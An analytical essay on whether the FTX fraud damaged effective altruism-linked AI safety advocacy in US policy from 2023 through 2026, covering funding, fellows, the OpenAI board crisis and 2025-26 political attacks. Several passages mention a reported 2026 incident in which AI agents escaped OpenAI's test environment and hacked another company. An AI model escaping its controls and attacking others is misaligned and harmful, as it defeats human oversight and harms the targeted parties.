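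The network grew after the bankruptcy. Besides the gifts to RAND, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner, about four times the cost of the first class of fellows. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, write that after ChatGPT's release the whole field moved much of its effort into policy and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants there. Matsakis reported that Open Philanthropy indirectly funded a new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and that the Center for AI Safety had registered its first federal lobbyist. The FTX collapse could still have harmed the network in ways that this growth hid.

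The second explanation is that its members had ordinary government credentials. This fits Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan well. Officials who took Matheny's advice were listening to a former intelligence research chief and White House colleague, and they didn't need an opinion of effective altruism to do so.

Open Philanthropy had expected most of the fellows to arrive without policy experience. Congressional offices took them because they understood the technology and cost the office nothing. Even the network's critics told Politico that it had grown largely because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise. Most placements began in 2022, so many of the first fellows were probably already in their posts when FTX collapsed. An office that wanted to react to the scandal would have had to give up a fellow it didn't have to pay.

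Some officials may have needed little persuading. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat that people in government had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists came to Washington. If he is right, officials had their own reasons to listen, so the advisers' donors mattered less and the network deserves less credit for what the government did.

No clear case separates these explanations, because the same people often had secure funding, good credentials and scarce skills. A Washington AI group with similar staff but funding from FTX would make a useful comparison. The Federation of American Scientists, which received $1 million from the FTX Future Fund, comes closest, but we could not learn much from one grant to an established organisation.

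Politico's report was a small test of whether the association did any damage. Brendan Bordelon's article tied the network to effective altruism, which it called a movement that Bankman-Fried had made famous. Within days, Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, repeated the findings in Fortune and described the influence as covert. Biden still signed the order, but his staff had presumably almost finished the text by then, so this shows only that the story did not stop the order at the last moment.

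Horizon also kept access to both parties. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, claims that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. A single placement can therefore affect government for much longer than a year.

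### What the network could not win or prove

The main American gain in 2023 was an executive order. Congress passed no law on frontier AI, although Horizon fellows worked for three of the senators leading on the subject and Blumenthal and Hawley had a licensing plan ready. Part of the reason is that a bill needs majorities in both chambers and usually 60 votes in the Senate, while an executive order needs the president's signature and the agreement of a much smaller group of officials. Advisers and fellows are well suited to persuading such a group, but they have much less to offer a legislator who fears losing votes or donors.

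The grants do not show how much the network achieved, even inside the White House. Donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner acknowledged in its article on Buchanan. Moskovitz's money may have given Matheny and Buchanan a larger platform without changing their views. Campos and Schiff explain that effective altruists try to judge a grant by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. By that standard, a fellow achieves very little by drafting a clause that another aide would have drafted, but may achieve a great deal by asking an important question in a meeting that nobody else would have asked.

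Meetings of that kind rarely leave a public record. People close to this work say outsiders underestimate it because those who contribute to something like an executive order cannot talk about it. That is probably true, but the secrecy also makes their claims impossible to check, and people who have spent years on a strategy would like to think it worked. Any harm from the FTX collapse would be just as hard to see.

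## The scandal as an argument against AI safety, in 2023 and later

Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had no bearing on whether AI models need testing, so it could hurt AI safety policy only if opponents used it as an argument and officials believed them. That is hard to achieve because officials have to know what effective altruism is, think less of it because of FTX, and connect it with the person asking for a policy. Someone with a motive and a platform also has to tell them about the connection.

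Suppose a senator hears a RAND researcher testify about AI and biological weapons. The senator will hold FTX against the researcher only after a colleague, lobbyist or reporter explains that Open Philanthropy funds both RAND and effective altruism, and that Bankman-Fried was part of that movement. The senator may well answer that RAND's money didn't come from Bankman-Fried.

Research on other scandals suggests that the damage spreads more easily to organizations that resemble the one at fault. In experiments that Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout, both marketing researchers, reported in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), a scandal at one brand was more likely to damage a competitor if the two brands seemed similar. Denying the same problem helped a competitor if people already suspected it, but hurt it if they did not. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich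 Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve found a similar pattern among real customers in *Undeserved Loss* (2009). After a scandal at the Swedish insurer Skandia, savers also withdrew money from funds run by innocent companies, especially those that resembled Skandia.

An AI safety charity has little in common with a cryptocurrency exchange, since it holds no customer deposits that it could steal. Its links to Bankman-Fried were a shared philosophy and sometimes a grant, which mattered only to people who thought the philosophy had led to the fraud. The experiments on denial also suggest that AI safety advocates had good reason not to bring up FTX themselves in 2023, since many of the people they met had probably not made the connection. But savers can easily move their money to another fund, while an official who needed someone to explain frontier models in 2023 had few alternatives, so these studies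 may overstate how readily officials would have turned advocates away.

### Critics made the link early

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, connected the scandal with AI safety less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, noted that Bankman-Fried had brought effective altruism under scrutiny, but complained that the movement's influence on AI research was getting less attention. She thought the movement was creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. WIRED published the article on the morning of 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

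FTX gave Gebru a topical opening, but her argument did not depend on Bankman-Fried's dishonesty. The same was true of much of the later criticism. By the end of 2023 Politico had reported on effective altruists in Westminster and Washington, and it returned to the subject in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Its sources called the movement a cult, and complained that its members were mostly white and privileged and that its donors wanted to protect leading AI companies from competition. The article mentions Bankman-Fried in a joke by the biosecurity researcher Nancy Connell, who remarks that effective altruists like to go by three initials, "like SBF".

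Some of this criticism affected AI safety's reputation. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told Politico that he now preferred to call his field "systems safety", because "AI safety" was "a tainted word now". He blamed this on effective altruists taking over the discussion, not on FTX. Two Democrats in Congress were also unconvinced that extinction should be the priority. Senator Cory Booker worried more about AI already in use, such as software that selects job applicants. Representative Ted Lieu had signed the extinction statement in May, but in November he was no longer sure that AI posed such a threat. He wondered why tech-funded groups did not also ask him to regulate facial recognition.

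Some people had a motive to attack AI safety and access to national newspapers and magazines, but they had much less money and organisation than its supporters. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, told Politico that many people in technology disagreed with the movement but lacked "funding or organizations to make a counter-position". He called the funding for AI policy fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided".

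Some critics depended on the movement's donors. Two biosecurity researchers spoke to Politico anonymously because they feared retaliation from EA-linked groups that funded their organisations, and an AI researcher was afraid of losing funding. Such fear would have kept some criticism private, whether or not any donor would have punished them. Samuel Hammond, an economist sympathetic to effective altruism, disputed the picture of poor critics facing a rich movement. He said that billions of dollars had gone into left-wing politics in the previous three years. But little of that money paid for people in Congress to argue against frontier AI rules.

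### The companies were not yet opponents

The AI companies could have paid for such a campaign, but in 2023 the best-known ones were asking for regulation or at least accepting it in principle, as Altman did before the Senate and seven companies did in their promises to the White House. OpenAI could hardly dismiss extinction risk as a fantasy of Bankman-Fried's friends, because its chief executive had signed the statement. Anthropic had even less reason to bring up FTX, which had been one of its largest investors.

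Some companies were already resisting binding rules in Europe. Kraus (2025) recalls in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that France joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, only 18 months after proposing that the Act cover them. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the cost of complying "could kill Mistral". His argument was economic and did not depend on the FTX scandal.

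American companies faced a similar choice once California's legislature took up SB 1047, the safety-testing bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024, while Anthropic decided after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposed strict AI rules. It started with more than $100 million, and nothing like it had existed in 2023, the year of the Bletchley summit.

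### Seventeen days in October

Politico's report on the AI fellows in Washington appeared on 13 October 2023, and Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. Bankman-Fried was on trial throughout those 17 days. The jury convicted him on 2 November, the day Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. If FTX could discredit AI safety with officials, it should have done so then, because newspapers were covering the fraud heavily and Politico had just described the movement's people inside government.

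But these dates prove little, because officials had probably almost finished the order when the report appeared, and the Bletchley invitations had already gone out. The scandal could have been quite harmful without stopping policies that were so far along.

Paul Christiano's appointment is a better test, because officials had public warning of his ties to effective altruism and time to choose someone else. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals and one of the groups that had taken FTX money. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the new American institute's parent agency objected to his expected appointment because of those ties. The Commerce Department still made him the institute's head of AI safety in April. This is one case, and Christiano was an unusually well-qualified researcher. The objections also suggest that effective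 altruism had become a liability inside at least one agency.

### A second source of stigma

By then the staff had a more recent reason than FTX to distrust effective altruists. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner of CSET and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats.

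Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had nearly destroyed the world's most famous AI company because they feared what it was building. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. That finding came out in March 2024 and got far less attention than the crisis.

The OpenAI crisis came too late to affect the order or the summit, but it makes later damage hard to attribute to FTX. Bankman-Fried's fraud suggested that effective altruists could be dishonest with money, while the OpenAI crisis suggested that they would use whatever power they had to impose their beliefs, even if they wrecked a company. An official who avoided them in 2024 might have had either in mind. Later attacks are closer to the second accusation. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models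 for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, for example, accused effective altruists of thinking that their moral reasoning entitled them to override constitutional processes. It cited investors from Qatar as evidence that Anthropic took money from bad people.

### What opponents said in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration was hostile to AI safety before it started talking about effective altruism. In February 2025, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In April, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era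 censorship", Kraus reports.

That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules its rivals could not afford. He was replying to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark argued that people should admit that AI frightened them. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traces much of the quarrel to state laws on AI. The White House had supported a ten-year ban on such laws. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and, when it failed, endorsed a California bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also publicly supported Kamala Harris for president.

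In November Sacks criticised the donors, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used a billion dollars to turn Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Bankman-Fried, Moskovitz, Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

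Bankman-Fried made this list look worse, but he accounted for little of the money. Weiss-Blatt named Open Philanthropy as "by far" the largest donor. The FTX Future Fund's AI safety grants came to about $32 million, roughly 3 per cent of a billion, although FTX's share would be much larger if her total includes the investment in Anthropic. The poll also doesn't show that donors changed anyone's mind, since China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect opinions of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what these donors paid groups to warn about.

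The attacks became much more frequent in September 2026. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer traces them to the warnings of that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another company. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI might kill everyone, and three days later Amodei called for slower development. Altman and other company heads supported Amodei.

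The Defense Department responded on social media with the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir likened the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*).

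The same month, a memo attacking the movement circulated in the White House. An outside political adviser to Trump wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans, mentioned abortion and veganism, and called the Amodei family's ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot". The memo names Bankman-Fried but does not connect any of these charges to him.

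The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, made much more use of FTX that autumn. It argued that effective altruists had planned the public alarm over the hacking incident and Coxon's resignation. One organiser of an open letter had worked at a charity that received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. The fund had also supported Redwood Research, which helped investigate the incident, and one of Redwood's founders had once dated an FTX executive. The Review inferred a plot mainly from shared donors, old jobs and forum accounts. People in a small field would have such ties even if they had planned nothing together.

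| Attack | Date | Main charge | Use of FTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris | February 2025 | Fear of AI kills a new industry | None reported |
| Cruz on a nonprofit | April 2025 | Safety standards hide censorship | None reported |
| Sacks on Anthropic | October 2025 | The company wants rules that hurt rivals | None reported |
| Sacks on donors | November 2025 | Donors paid for distrust of AI | Bankman-Fried on a list of donors |
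| Defense Department | September 2026 | The movement is un-American | None reported |
| Sankar | September 2026 | AI safety resembles Marxism-Leninism | None reported |
| White House memo | September 2026 | The movement is a fringe cult | Names him, without tying a charge to him |
| The Stanford Review | Autumn 2026 | Effective altruists staged a crisis | Grants and personal ties |

Bankman-Fried appears in three of these eight attacks, and only the Stanford Review built much of an argument on him. The true number may be higher, because news reports quote only part of what politicians say. Reporters often bring up FTX themselves, as Scribner does in a background paragraph, so readers may associate the attacks with the fraud even when the attackers do not mention it.

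Critics on the left discussed Bankman-Fried more. In October 2026 a writer in The New Republic treated him as an example of how effective altruism excuses the pursuit of wealth and power. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, Futrelle (2026) wrote that the movement had far worse faults than the AI doomerism that annoyed Trump. Someone who shared these complaints about billionaires and their morals could still want strict rules for AI.

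### Would another label have worked as well?

The attacks could be delayed damage from the FTX scandal. They grew as states passed laws and company heads asked for a slowdown. Without the fraud, "effective altruist" might have remained a mildly flattering description that few politicians bothered to attack. The conviction also makes any list of donors look more sinister, and it gave people in AI safety another reason to distance themselves from the movement. Their opponents now present that distancing as concealment. Amodei says he is not a member, but the adviser who wrote the White House memo could still point to the marriage of Amodei's sister to Holden Karnofsky.

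The timing fits this view, but it would look the same if FTX had never failed, because opponents attack when they have something to lose. The content of the eight attacks is more useful evidence. Without Bankman-Fried, the Pentagon's slogan would be the same, the memo would lose one name, and Sacks would still have Open Philanthropy, the largest donor on his list. Even the Stanford Review would keep most of its links, because it relies more on grants from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

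Trump's allies also associated AI safety with censorship, globalism and "woke" politics. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, records that Sacks dismissed state laws against discrimination by algorithms as "ideological meddling". Those laws came from AI ethics, not effective altruism, and had nothing to do with FTX. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, explains the September campaign as an attempt to discredit wider worry about AI before it led to legislation. If FTX had survived, it might even have been a better target for the campaign, since Bankman-Fried had donated so much to Democrats.

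The wider retreat from AI safety also has explanations that do not involve the scandal. Kraus attributes it mainly to Trump's influence, competition with China, industry pressure and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. France had begun to change its position a year before Trump's election.

In the one reported case of lost access, some of Anthropic's staff asked, months before the memo, whether Amodei could meet the president. White House officials advised against it because, as one of them told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. This is the kind of political harm the scandal could have caused, but the reason the official gave was not the fraud. Curi and Caputo's sources described Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his warnings about AI. FTX seems likely to have made the attacks on effective altruism slightly more effective, but very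 unlikely to have caused them.

The movement may have recovered from the worst of the scandal by then. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in November 2026 that it was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York. He wanted to use the attacks to explain the movement's ideas to people who had become curious, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). His optimism is not surprising, since his job is to promote the movement.

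### High attention again in autumn 2026

Public attention to AI rose sharply again in 2026, but this time AI safety had organised opponents, including the president. The newsletter thezvi, whose author wants stricter AI policy, quotes the pollster David Shor's finding that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Shor also found that 64 per cent of voters thought AI could well threaten humanity's survival. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Forlini notes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign.

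Members of Congress still consulted people with links to effective altruism. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington that autumn to meet one representative, about six more came in to ask questions such as how much time was left. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, at which Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, presented a slide about the hacking incident. One witness was the president of METR, the organisation that had grown out of ARC Evals. Senators wanted METR's expertise even though its former parent had taken FTX money and the White House was attacking the movement it came from. An observer quoted in the newsletter found senators of both parties well informed and in favour of new legislation, though he was plainly delighted and may have judged them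 too favourably.

Ted Lieu also changed his mind again. According to The Stanford Review, he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, and wrote that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Since his doubts in November 2023, Bankman-Fried's conviction had been followed by a prison sentence and years of jokes about effective altruists, but neither kept Lieu from acting once he had an actual incident to respond to. As a Democrat, he also had little reason to care what Trump's advisers thought of the movement. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended bill on frontier AI the same day as Lieu's.

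The administration had become more cautious before it started posting slogans. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, because some of them could find weaknesses in software extraordinarily quickly. In June Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI and national security, which Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets as signs of a more careful approach. Officials were thus willing to act on some of the dangers AI safety advocates had described, as long as they could treat them as security matters. But Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei and Altman wanted, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes White House staff still working to override state AI laws.

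The attacks were worst in 2026, when fewer Americans recognised Bankman-Fried's name than in 2023, the year of his trial. This suggests that disgust at the fraud did not drive them. High attention to AI made officials more willing to listen to safety advocates in both years, but by 2026 it also gave opponents a stronger reason to discredit them, because Congress might pass a law. The two years differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of stigma. By 2026 there was a different president, the AI companies were far richer, and AI agents had attacked a real company, which probably did more to persuade senators than any advocate could have.
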